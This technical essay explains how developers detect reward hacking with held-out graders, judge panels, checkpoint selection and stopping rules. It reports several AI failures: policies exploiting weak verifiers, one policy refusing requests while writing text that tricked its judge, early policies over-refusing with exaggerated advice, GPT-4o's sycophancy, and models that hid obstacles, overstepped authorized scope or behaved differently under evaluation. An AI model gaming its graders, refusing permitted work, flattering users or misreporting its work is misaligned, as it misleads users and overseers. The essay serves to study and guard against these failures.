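*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) split its human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. One model supplied the training reward, and the other was used only to evaluate the policy. Their scores agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training scored the policy higher than the held-out model did. Larger reward models were more robust.

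This test can't detect a mistake that both reward models learned from the same raters. Write the training model's score as q + s + e₁ and the test model's as q + s + e₂, where q is quality, s is a shared bias and each e is a model's own error. The gap between the scores is e₁ − e₂, so the shared bias cancels out, and a policy that exploits it raises both scores together. Bai and colleagues called the experiments "not conclusive" because the two models might fail in the same ways.

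They also reported that some of their early policies answered almost any sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice to seek professional help. When collecting data on harmful requests, the researchers had asked raters to pick the *more* harmful response, so the comparisons taught the reward model what to avoid but contained few examples of a thoughtful reply. A random split would probably have hidden this problem, because both halves of the data would have had the same gap.

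New prompts can also differ from real use. When crowdworkers compared checkpoints directly, the policies had improved much less than the reward model predicted. A good part of the difference arose because the policy wrote only the last reply of a conversation produced by other models in the automatic evaluation, while the policies wrote the replies throughout the conversations with crowdworkers.

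Touvron and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, checked for divergence with a more general reward model trained on several open datasets. They had seen none and suggested that regularly updating the policy and its reward models might be preventing it. Their chat model's advantage over ChatGPT was smaller when GPT-4 judged the answers than when their own reward models did, though its win rate was still above 60% with GPT-4 as judge.

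Human raters judged the two models to be even closer. On a separate set of about 4,000 prompts, they preferred the largest Llama 2 model 36% of the time and called a tie 31.5% of the time, which is a win rate of about 52% if a tie counts as half a win. The prompts differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but agreement between two reward models is weak evidence that either one agrees with people.

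### A panel that applies the same rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI published the fullest test of a held-out grader in rubric training in May 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each field they trained once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The other settings were identical, including a KL coefficient of 0.01.

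A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the policies but was not used in training. The panel received the same answers, rubrics and grading instructions as the verifier, so any gap between the panel's and the verifier's scores came from how the models applied the rubric.

To track this gap, the researchers defined an *exploitation rate*. At each checkpoint, they found the criteria that the verifier marked as met but had marked as unmet 25 steps earlier. Then

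exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If ten criteria of equal weight are newly credited and all three judges reject four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion that only two judges reject doesn't count, so the researchers consider the rate a lower bound.

| Run | Verifier's agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate |
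|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak verifier | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong verifier | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak verifier | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong verifier | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak medical verifier wrongly passed only about 10% of all criteria. But at the first check, 39% of its new credits were wrong, because mistakes are concentrated in this small group. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

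The exploitation rate can rise even when a policy isn't hacking any faster. Suppose a policy earns 60 real and 40 false credits between two early checkpoints, and 20 real and 40 false credits between two late ones. The rate rises from 40% to 67%, although the number of false credits hasn't changed. The rate measures how much of the *new* reward is false, which helps in deciding whether more training is worthwhile, but it doesn't measure how much worse the policy has become.

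The panel's own score is better evidence on that question. In the weak medical run, it rose from 0.246 to about 0.379 by step 250, stayed near there until step 350 and fell to 0.360 by step 450. The policy kept most of its gain, while the verifier's score continued to rise and gave no reason to stop.

HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, showed a similar peak. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the weak run scored 0.214 before training, 0.293 at step 200 and 0.277 at step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues write that this run lost 25% of its gain, but the scores they list give about 19%. The strong run reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed near that score. Each configuration had only one training run, so another random seed might move these peaks.

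The researchers also sorted 53,447 incorrect credits by the kind of mistake. In 36%, the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something that the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea in place of the exact one. The weak verifier gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as the strong one, but the proportions of the three mistakes were nearly the same. The panel's models probably make some of these mistakes too, though less often, and the exploitation rate can't include a mistake that the panel shares.

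### Judging the answers without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the same three models to compare answers from the starting model and the final medical policy trained with the strong verifier. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they weren't. The judges and the prompts were the same, so the reversal came from the instructions.

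The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain the pattern. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a list of symptoms, a particular fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Average answer length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Even a perfectly accurate verifier would have rewarded much of the added content, because it met the rubrics' criteria.

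The judges without the rubric still had their own criteria, which disadvantaged long answers. They were instructed to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer over a longer list with several mistakes. The factual-correctness scale also depended on the number of errors, so an answer three times as long with the same error rate would score lower. This seems to matter, because the researchers' separate count of claims found that, for a given prompt, answers that met more "contain" criteria had more wrong claims but nearly the same share of wrong claims.

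The size of the preference for the starting model is therefore uncertain. A simpler question, or a comparison by doctors, might have produced a smaller preference. But the trained policy's answers were also less relevant and far more padded, and each of the three judges preferred the starting model on at least 68% of prompts.

Both verifier errors and gaps in the rubric seem to have lowered quality. In medicine, the overall rating without the rubric fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. The strong verifier removed more than half of the loss in both fields, but not the part that came from gaps in the rubric.

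An outside benchmark may not expose that part either. When the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench, the policy's score had risen from 0.212 to 0.308, but the judges' overall rating without the rubrics fell slightly, from 4.64 to 4.41. HealthBench uses different prompts, rubrics and a different grader, but it also gives about three-quarters of its weight to content that an answer includes. General benchmarks have also missed biases that researchers deliberately added to a reward, so an evaluation needs to measure the qualities that training might damage.

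### What a panel costs and how well it agrees with experts

A panel of judges needs far more calls to grade each criterion separately than to grade the whole rubric at once. The medical rubrics had about 26 criteria per prompt. If each of three judges grades a whole rubric in one call, 300 prompts require 900 calls per checkpoint, or about 17,000 over 19 checkpoints. If each call covers only one criterion, the total is about 440,000. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the grading workload in terms of separate calls for each criterion, but their grading instructions cover the whole rubric at once.

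Scoring the criteria together is cheaper and seems good enough, since separating them changed the judges' agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 points on answers the experts had graded. Training required about a million verifier calls, because the policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt in each of five passes. The panel would therefore add less than 2% to the number of calls, though each call to a frontier model costs much more than one to GPT-4o-mini. The same study also has a cheaper signal based on the policy's own token probabilities.

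To check the panel, the researchers compared the models' grades with about 3,200 expert grades in each field. They measured agreement with *macro-F1*, which combines precision and recall separately for passes and fails, then averages the two results.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak verifier) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong verifier) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| The three panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
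| Rejection by all three members | 80.5 | 80.3 |

These scores are in the range that other studies report for agreement between human experts. The strong verifier scores level with the panel, so when the panel rejected 15–28% of the verifier's new credits, some of those rejections were probably mistakes by the panel. In those runs, the panel provides a second judgment that is no more accurate than the verifier's.

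A small difference on a fixed test can also become a large one in training. The weak verifier trailed the strong one by four to six points when measured against expert grades, but it gave about seven times as many incorrect credits when used to train a policy. The expert grades covered answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, models not trained to satisfy these rubrics, so they don't show how well the panel grades answers from a policy trained for hundreds of steps against a similar model.

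### When judges make the same mistakes

Three judges provide three independent opinions only if they make their mistakes independently. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0, three judges count as three. With ρ = 1, they count as one.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured these correlations on pairs of answers where they already knew which was better. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with labels from 100 people. *SynthAVE* (2026) studied labels for online products. In all three, the effective number of judges is far below the actual number.

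| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 combinations of model and prompt | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

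Choosing judges from different companies did not always make their errors less correlated. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, frontier models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three models from Google. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so changing the model family reduced it more than changing the prompt did.

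Unanimous verdicts are also less reliable than they look. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 questions and were right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. People disagree on many of these questions, so the result probably overstates the problem for clearer criteria.

A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. The *SynthAVE* panel beat all its members, though Kohli's panel did no better than its best member. Greater independence also doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. On one of Hossain and colleagues' two datasets, the three frontier judges reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven. On the other, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

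The correlation between the evaluator's errors and the training verifier's matters more for catching reward hacking than the correlations within the panel. Two of the frontier judges above, each wrong 8% of the time with an error correlation of 0.56, would both be wrong on about 4.8% of items, so when one errs, the other would err too about 60% of the time. The average correlation between a frontier judge and a small open one was 0.07. At those models' average accuracies, a frontier judge would repeat 14% of the small judge's mistakes. A frontier evaluator is therefore a good check on a small verifier but a poor one on another frontier model.

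Those figures describe ordinary answers, whereas training searches for answers that fool the verifier. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) tested whether such answers also fool a judge from another family. Exploits found against the smallest Qwen judge barely affected a Llama judge, but those found against larger Qwen judges partly worked on it. A better verifier may therefore make hacking rarer but the remaining exploits harder for a second judge to catch.

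Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reported an extreme case in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their held-out gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, which was also the strong verifier in the Scale AI study. They used its scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges, which then supplied the reward for several policies. Some of the small judges gave a score directly, while others first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning.

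With the direct judges, the hacking was visible in the gold judge's score, which fell while the training reward usually climbed to its maximum of 9. Larger direct judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. With the reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, slowly at first and then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

The researchers then read the answers of one of these policies, trained from Llama 3.1 8B. The policy was refusing users' requests and writing text that misled the judge into approving the refusals. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the trick didn't help. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1 in Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different prompts and a different scoring method. The policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons there and ranked above Gemini 2.5.

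The gold judge was not really independent, because the small judges had learned from its reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges on only its scores, the gold judge exposed the hacking again. Developers should avoid training a verifier on the reasoning of the model they plan to use as the evaluator. That precaution wouldn't have protected GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. Reading the answers was a much simpler check. All 100 that the researchers inspected used the same trick, so reading even a few would have revealed it.

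## Choosing a checkpoint from noisy scores and human judgement

Developers can also use a held-out evaluator after a run has ended. They save checkpoints at regular intervals during training, then score each one with the evaluator and keep the highest-scoring one. This doesn't constrain training or require anyone to predict when true performance will peak, but it does require disk space and test runs.

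Checkpoint selection is limited to the policies the run produced. If hacking begins in the first steps, as it did when Arunkumar and colleagues trained against the sufficiency verifier, the best checkpoint may be the starting model. The scores are also noisy, so the highest one is usually partly due to luck.

### How much of the best score is luck

Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 80%, and the developers test each on 100 tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points. The highest of ten independent normal draws is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The top checkpoint will therefore score about 86% on average, although it is no better than the other nine.

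The table gives the expected best score for other numbers of checkpoints and tasks, using the same approximation and a true score of 80%.

| Checkpoints | 100 tasks each | 400 tasks each | 2,500 tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84.7% | 82.3% | 80.9% |
| 10 | 86.2% | 83.1% | 81.2% |
| 20 | 87.5% | 83.7% | 81.5% |

In this example, luck makes the score misleading but doesn't harm the choice, because all the checkpoints are equally good. When checkpoints differ, noise also leads developers to pick the wrong one. If one checkpoint has a true score of 83% and the other nine have true scores of 80%, testing each on 100 tasks will rank the better one first only about a quarter of the time.

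Selection still helps on average, though by much less than the scores suggest. Let σ be the standard deviation of the checkpoints' true scores and s the standard error of each test. With ten checkpoints, the winner's measured score exceeds the average by about 1.54√(σ² + s²), while its true score exceeds the average by

1.54σ²/√(σ² + s²)

With a true spread of σ = 2 points and measurement noise of s = 4 points, the top-scoring checkpoint appears to be 6.9 points better than average but is really only 1.4 points better. Testing on 2,500 tasks instead of 100 cuts s to 0.8 and roughly doubles the real gain to 2.9 points. Perfect measurement would give 3.1.

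### Telling a decline from noise

To conclude that a policy has started to get worse, developers have to detect a difference between two checkpoints. Suppose true success falls from 80% to 77%. For a standard two-sided test at the 5% level to detect this 80% of the time, each checkpoint needs about

n = 7.85 × [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23]/0.03² ≈ 2,900

independent tasks, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². With 100 tasks each, the same test would detect the fall less than one time in ten.

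That calculation assumes a separate sample of tasks for each checkpoint. Testing both checkpoints on the same tasks usually requires fewer tasks, because a task that is easy for one tends to be easy for the other. The comparison then depends only on tasks where the results differ. If D is the share of tasks where they differ and Δ is the fall, the number of tasks needed is 7.85 × (D − Δ²)/Δ².

| Share of tasks where the results differ | Tasks needed to detect a fall of 3 points |
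|---|---|
| 34% (no better than separate samples) | 2,900 |
| 15% | 1,300 |
| 7% | 600 |

Pairing can't remove the randomness in the policy's own sampling. Suppose the policy always solves half the tasks, and its success rate on the other half falls from 60% to 54%, which lowers the average from 80% to 77%. Two attempts at one of the harder tasks often differ even with the same checkpoint, so pairing reduces the number of tasks needed to detect this drop only to about 2,100. Developers with fewer tasks can average four attempts at each. They then need only about 540 tasks, but about the same total number of attempts.

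True performance seldom jumps between neighbouring checkpoints, so the scores of a checkpoint's neighbours also help estimate its performance. Averaging the scores of three neighbouring checkpoints, each tested on a different set of 100 tasks, reduces the standard error from 4 points to 2.3. Averaging will blur a peak that lasts only one checkpoint, but a peak that narrow is more likely to be noise.

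In *Classification and Regression Trees*, Breiman, Friedman and colleagues (1984) used a cautious rule for a similar choice, picking the simplest decision tree whose error was within one standard error of the lowest. The equivalent here is the earliest checkpoint within one standard error of the top score. If two checkpoints look equally good, the earlier one has had less training in which to learn exploits that the evaluator misses.

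Developers choosing one checkpoint to release need to know only how good that checkpoint is. If they are deciding whether future runs should stop at step 300, they also need to account for variation between training runs, because this run may just have happened to do well at that step. Suppose the success rate at a given step has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across random seeds. Testing a single run on 1,000 tasks then estimates the training recipe's average success rate with a standard error of 3.3 points. Testing that run on 10,000 tasks would reduce the error only to 3.0 points, whereas testing five runs on 1,000 tasks each would reduce it to 1.5.

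### The Linux agents' checkpoints

*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* provides real scores to compare with these calculations. Its agents trained for 1,000 steps under four rewards. All four gave credit for gaining administrator rights, and some added a bonus for using fewer rounds or less computing time. The researchers tested a checkpoint every 100 steps on 100 held-out runs, in environments whose passwords, file names and vulnerable programs did not appear in training.

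| Reward | Selected step | Held-out success (95% interval) | Success at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 200 | 88% (80.2–93.0) | 83% |
| With round bonus | 400 | 90% (82.6–94.5) | 75% |
| With time bonus | 300 | 90% (82.6–94.5) | 87% |
| With both bonuses | 200 | 87% (79.0–92.2) | 79% |

The researchers attribute the falls to overfitting, since success on the training scenarios stayed high, but picking the best-scoring checkpoint could alone account for part of them. If a run's true success rate had stayed at 85% for all ten checkpoints, its best score would be about 90% on average and its last score 85%, a fall of 5 points. The score fell by the same amount under the success-only reward and by 3 points under the time bonus. For the time bonus, the interval around the selected score also includes the final one.

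The round bonus is a stronger case. A flat run would show a 15-point gap between its best and last scores less than 2% of the time. Comparing the final checkpoints with each other also avoids the problem of a lucky peak. At step 1,000, agents trained with the two rewards that included the round bonus averaged 77%, and those trained with the two that didn't averaged 85%, a difference of about two standard errors. The agents' habit of trying familiar attacks before looking for evidence may explain the difference. However, the intervals cover only chance variation in the test runs, and a second training run with the same reward might have ended with a different score.

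The researchers chose the time bonus at step 300. It tied with the round bonus on success within 20 rounds, but did better when the agents had 60 rounds, at 92% against 90%. Its success at the final step, 1,000, was also higher. A lead of two runs in a hundred is weak evidence, but the final score is a sensible tie-breaker, because picking a slightly wrong step matters little if performance barely changes over the rest of a run.

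The chosen agent succeeded in 112 of 120 runs, or 93.3%, on 12 other scenarios that had been kept out of every training decision. A later check with the same prompt and 240 new runs gave 90.0%. Neither figure influenced the choice of checkpoint, so the difference shows how far scores can move by chance alone.

All eight failures in the first test came from one scenario, an escape from a software container, whose type of vulnerability the researchers had deliberately left out of training. The agent solved it in 2 of 10 runs and solved the other 11 scenarios every time. More runs on the same scenarios would estimate the 93.3% success rate more precisely but would reveal little about other unfamiliar vulnerabilities. To learn about those, developers need more kinds of task, because ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent tests of how well a skill transfers.

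### How repeated use wears out a held-out set

The simplest remedy for an inflated winning score is to choose the checkpoint on one set of tasks and test it once on another. The second score is an unbiased estimate of performance on tasks of that kind, but only as long as it doesn't influence later choices.

Developers usually check the held-out scores, adjust the reward or the KL coefficient, and train again. Twenty runs with ten checkpoints each produce 200 scores. If all 200 checkpoints have a true success rate of 80%, the best of them will score about 90% on 100 tasks by chance. Because each adjustment is based on scores from those same tasks, it can also fit the next run to them, which inflates the best score beyond what chance alone would produce.

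In *The Reusable Holdout* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues generated data with 10,000 features and random labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their procedure kept features that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both the training set and the held-out set, then combined the strongest ones. With 500 features, the classifier scored about 63% on the held-out set. The score was inflated because each decision to keep a feature had used the held-out set, even though nobody had trained on it in the ordinary sense.

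Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits how much each answer reveals about the held-out set. For each question, it computes the score on both the training set and the held-out set. If the two scores are close, it reports the training score, which discloses almost nothing about the held-out data. If they are far apart, it reports the held-out score with a little random noise added. It also adds noise to the threshold for "close". The held-out set then stays reliable for a very large number of questions, as long as the scores are far apart on only a limited number of them.

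Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly and see their scores on a leaderboard. The leaderboard changes only when a new entry beats the previous best score by more than a set margin. Entrants therefore never see small differences, which are mostly noise, and the possible error in the reported best score grows very slowly with the number of entries.

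One version automatically sets the margin at one standard error of the paired difference between the new checkpoint and the best so far. For two checkpoints that differ on 15% of 1,000 tasks, the margin is about 1.2 points. A checkpoint that gains 0.8 points would not replace the current best, and the developers would see no new score. The rule is suited to deciding which checkpoint to keep, but not to studying when performance declined, because it hides the scores below the best.

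Developers who can generate tasks automatically can take the more direct approach of drawing new ones for each round of choices. The Linux agents' environments came from ten automatic task generators. But new tasks from an old generator share its quirks, so developers should keep at least one kind of task unused until the end.

These methods deal with chance features of a sample, but they don't correct a flaw in the evaluator. If the evaluator favours long answers, every round of selection will move the final policy toward longer answers. Selection applies far less pressure than training, since picking one checkpoint out of ten conveys at most 3.3 bits of information, but over dozens of runs developers can gradually end up partly optimising for the held-out evaluator.

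### Human preference under heavy optimisation

Human judgement is the usual check on such an evaluator. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it to measure how far a reward model could be trusted. They trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained several policies against an early version of that model, using different KL penalties so that some policies moved much further from the starting model than others. People compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

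With light optimisation, people liked the summaries more, as the reward model predicted. With heavier optimisation, their preference fell below the prediction and then declined, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. Choosing among the most heavily trained policies by training reward would therefore have tended to select the worst. The policies came from separate runs rather than successive checkpoints of one run, so the experiment does not show at which step a given run goes wrong.

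The study also tested ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. ROUGE agreed with people's choices about 57% of the time when both summaries came from the supervised models. When both came from the policy trained on human feedback, agreement dropped to about 50%, no better than chance. An evaluator that ranks early checkpoints fairly well can therefore be useless for later ones, so developers need to compare it with human judgements again near the end of a run.

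People are noisy evaluators too. Stiennon and colleagues found that hired raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Suppose people prefer one checkpoint's answers to a fixed set of reference answers 65% of the time, and a later checkpoint's 60% of the time. Detecting that drop with 80% power takes about 1,500 comparisons per checkpoint.

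Having people compare the two checkpoints directly is cheaper. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a common way to turn preferences into ratings, the earlier checkpoint should win about 55% of those comparisons. About 700 comparisons are enough to detect this, which is still too many to repeat at every checkpoint. Panels of language models can grade more answers for the same money, but they may share the verifier's mistakes. It is reasonable to use automatic scores to narrow the choice to a few checkpoints and have people make the final comparison.

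### GPT-4o: good scores and uneasy testers

User preference can mislead as well. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

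OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before it released the update. Offline evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. Some of the model behaviour specialists who spent time talking to the model thought it felt slightly off, mostly in tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users and later called that the wrong decision.

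A larger A/B test would probably not have prevented the mistake. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B tests also used those ratings as one of their measures. The conversations were new, but the tests still judged the model partly by what it had been trained to maximize, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to score well. Adding more users would have made the results more precise without removing this bias.

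Willison (2025), a software developer who commented on the account when it appeared, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers, though that is easier to see in hindsight. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of bad updates and 20% of good ones. When they feel uneasy, the chance that the update is bad is about 31%. Blocking every such update would block more good ones than bad. But 31% is about three times the usual risk, which easily justifies a delay while someone works out what feels wrong and writes a test for it.

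OpenAI has since said that it will let behaviour problems block a release even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also planned to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let volunteers try some versions early.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that internal tests stopped

In September 2026 OpenAI made the opposite decision and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's internal tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking with the user.

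The model had improved in other ways. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less prone to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. An average of all the results might have favoured release, but OpenAI treated staying within scope and reporting honestly as requirements that gains elsewhere could not offset. The comparison was also demanding, because OpenAI had presented the already released GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

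Developers can apply the same approach to checkpoints by first rejecting any that fail a behavioural requirement and then choosing the best performer among the rest. But each added requirement makes it more likely that a sound model will be rejected because of noise. With ten independent tests, each of which wrongly fails a sound model 5% of the time, about 40% of sound models will fail at least one. Repeating a failed test on new prompts, and rejecting the model only if it fails again, cuts this to about 2.5%. But if each test detects a real fault 80% of the time, requiring two failures lowers the detection rate to 64%. For a fault as serious as deception, developers may prefer to reject a model after one failure and accept the extra false alarms.

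Neither case is evidence that training had continued past saturation. OpenAI attributes GPT-4o's sycophancy mainly to several changes that each looked useful alone but together weakened the reward signal that had limited the sycophancy. Its stated reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra describe the model's behaviour without identifying what in training caused it. In either case, an earlier checkpoint might have been better or might have had the same fault.

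Nearly two months later, OpenAI released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Some problems with honest reporting remained. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model was similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

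The same report found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could tell when it was under evaluation. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its scores will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use. Developers also need to use tests that closely resemble real work and keep checking the model's behaviour after release, because adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't fix this problem.

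## Rules for stopping a run

A stopping rule ends a run while training is still in progress. Developers who save checkpoints can always go back to an earlier one, so stopping too late mainly wastes computing time. It also produces more noisy scores, which makes developers more likely to choose a checkpoint that scored well by chance. Stopping too early loses improvement that no saved checkpoint contains. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected gold reward much as early stopping did, but developers usually have to set the penalty in advance, whereas they can decide when to stop using scores as they come in.

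### Stopping after repeated falls

A *patience rule* stops training after k consecutive falls in a held-out score and keeps the checkpoint with the best score. The software compares each score with the previous one and resets the count to zero if the score has not fallen. If k = 2 and the scores are 61, 64, 66, 65, 66, 64 and 63, the fall to 65 sets the count to one, the recovery to 66 resets it, and the falls to 64 and 63 end the run. The developers then keep one of the two checkpoints that scored 66. The candidates should include the starting model, in case hacking begins in the first steps.

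*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to a shared computing platform, where many customers train models on the same GPUs. When a run's held-out score falls twice in a row, the platform ends the run, saves its best checkpoint and gives the GPUs to another job.

They tested the rule in a simulator with 200 jobs, 80% of which were reinforcement learning from human feedback. In about 60% of those runs, the policy hacked its reward, and the held-out score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the rest, the score kept rising until the end, apart from noise. The platform evaluated each of these runs after every 15% of its training.

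The researchers compared the patience rule with two others. One stopped every reinforcement learning run at a fixed point. The other stopped a run when its training loss improved by less than 2% over three checkpoints.

| Rule | Stopped runs that were hacking (precision) | Hacking runs stopped (recall) | False-positive rate | Planned compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive falls | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% | 9.9% |
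| Fixed stop at 65% of the run | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% | 31.7% |
| Loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% | 3.2% |

The loss rule did badly because the simulated loss levelled off at about the same point in hacking runs and healthy ones. The fixed stop saved the most compute, but only because it also stopped healthy runs.

The rule that stops every reinforcement learning run has a published false-positive rate of 64.5%, although its rate among healthy reinforcement learning runs should be 100%. The published figure makes sense if the healthy jobs also include the platform's simpler fine-tuning jobs, which the rule doesn't stop. Among healthy reinforcement learning runs alone, the patience rule's rate would then be about 2.3%, which is still low.

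With k = 1, the platform stopped 127 jobs instead of 93. With k = 3 it stopped 57, and with k = 4 only two, because a run that peaks two-thirds of the way through has few evaluations left. Testing after every 5% of training saved 24.1% of the planned compute, while testing after every 30% saved 0.7%.

The rule also worked fairly well with moderate noise. When Zhang and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.01 to 0.05, precision fell from 100% to 91% and recall from 100% to 89%. At 0.12, precision was 81% and recall was 70%. In these tests, the scores of hacking runs fell by 0.10 to 0.30 after their peaks, so at the highest noise level the error in a single score could be as large as the whole decline.

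All these results depend on the shapes of the simulated curves. Every simulated reinforcement learning run either peaks and falls or rises to the end, so two consecutive falls nearly always mean the run has passed its peak. No simulated run levels off and stays there. Zhang and colleagues describe both kinds of curve as idealisations and say the main missing test is on records of real training runs.

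### False alarms on a flat run

If a policy has stopped improving but isn't getting worse, and each held-out score has independent noise, the rule with k = 2 stops the run within ten evaluations about 77% of the time. Three consecutive scores are equally likely to come in any of six orders, so the chance of two falls in a row is one in six. Ten evaluations contain eight overlapping sets of three, and only 822,041 of the 3,628,800 possible orders of ten different scores avoid two consecutive falls.

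| Evaluations | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 52% | 11% | 2% |
| 10 | 77% | 23% | 4% |
| 20 | 97% | 47% | 11% |

Testing on more tasks does not reduce false alarms on a flat run. The rule uses only the order of the scores, so it triggers just as often with 10,000 tasks per evaluation as with 100. Evaluating more often, which saved compute in the simulator, makes false alarms more likely because it gives the scores more chances to fall twice.

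Assuming independent noise may also understate the chance of a stop for larger k. Under that assumption, a score that is low by chance will probably be followed by a higher one, which resets the counter. If the policy's performance instead drifts up and down at random, with each change independent of the last, a fall is as likely after a fall as after a rise. The chance of a stop within ten evaluations is then 83% for k = 2. For k = 3 it is 46%, which is twice the figure in the table.

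Another common version of patience stops a run after k evaluations without a new best score. It can catch a slow decline interrupted by small recoveries, but it also stops flat runs much sooner. With k = 3 and independent noise, it stops a flat run within ten evaluations 95% of the time, compared with 23% for a rule that requires three consecutive falls.

Stopping a flat run can be reasonable. If the policy really has saturated, further training has little to offer and gives it more time to find exploits. But two consecutive falls don't establish that the policy has started hacking, and a pause doesn't establish that the run won't improve again. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's score stayed near its peak for about five evaluations before it declined. Five flat scores contain two consecutive falls 42% of the time, so the rule might well have stopped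 that run before the decline. Stopping then would have lost nothing, but the rule would have been triggered by chance.

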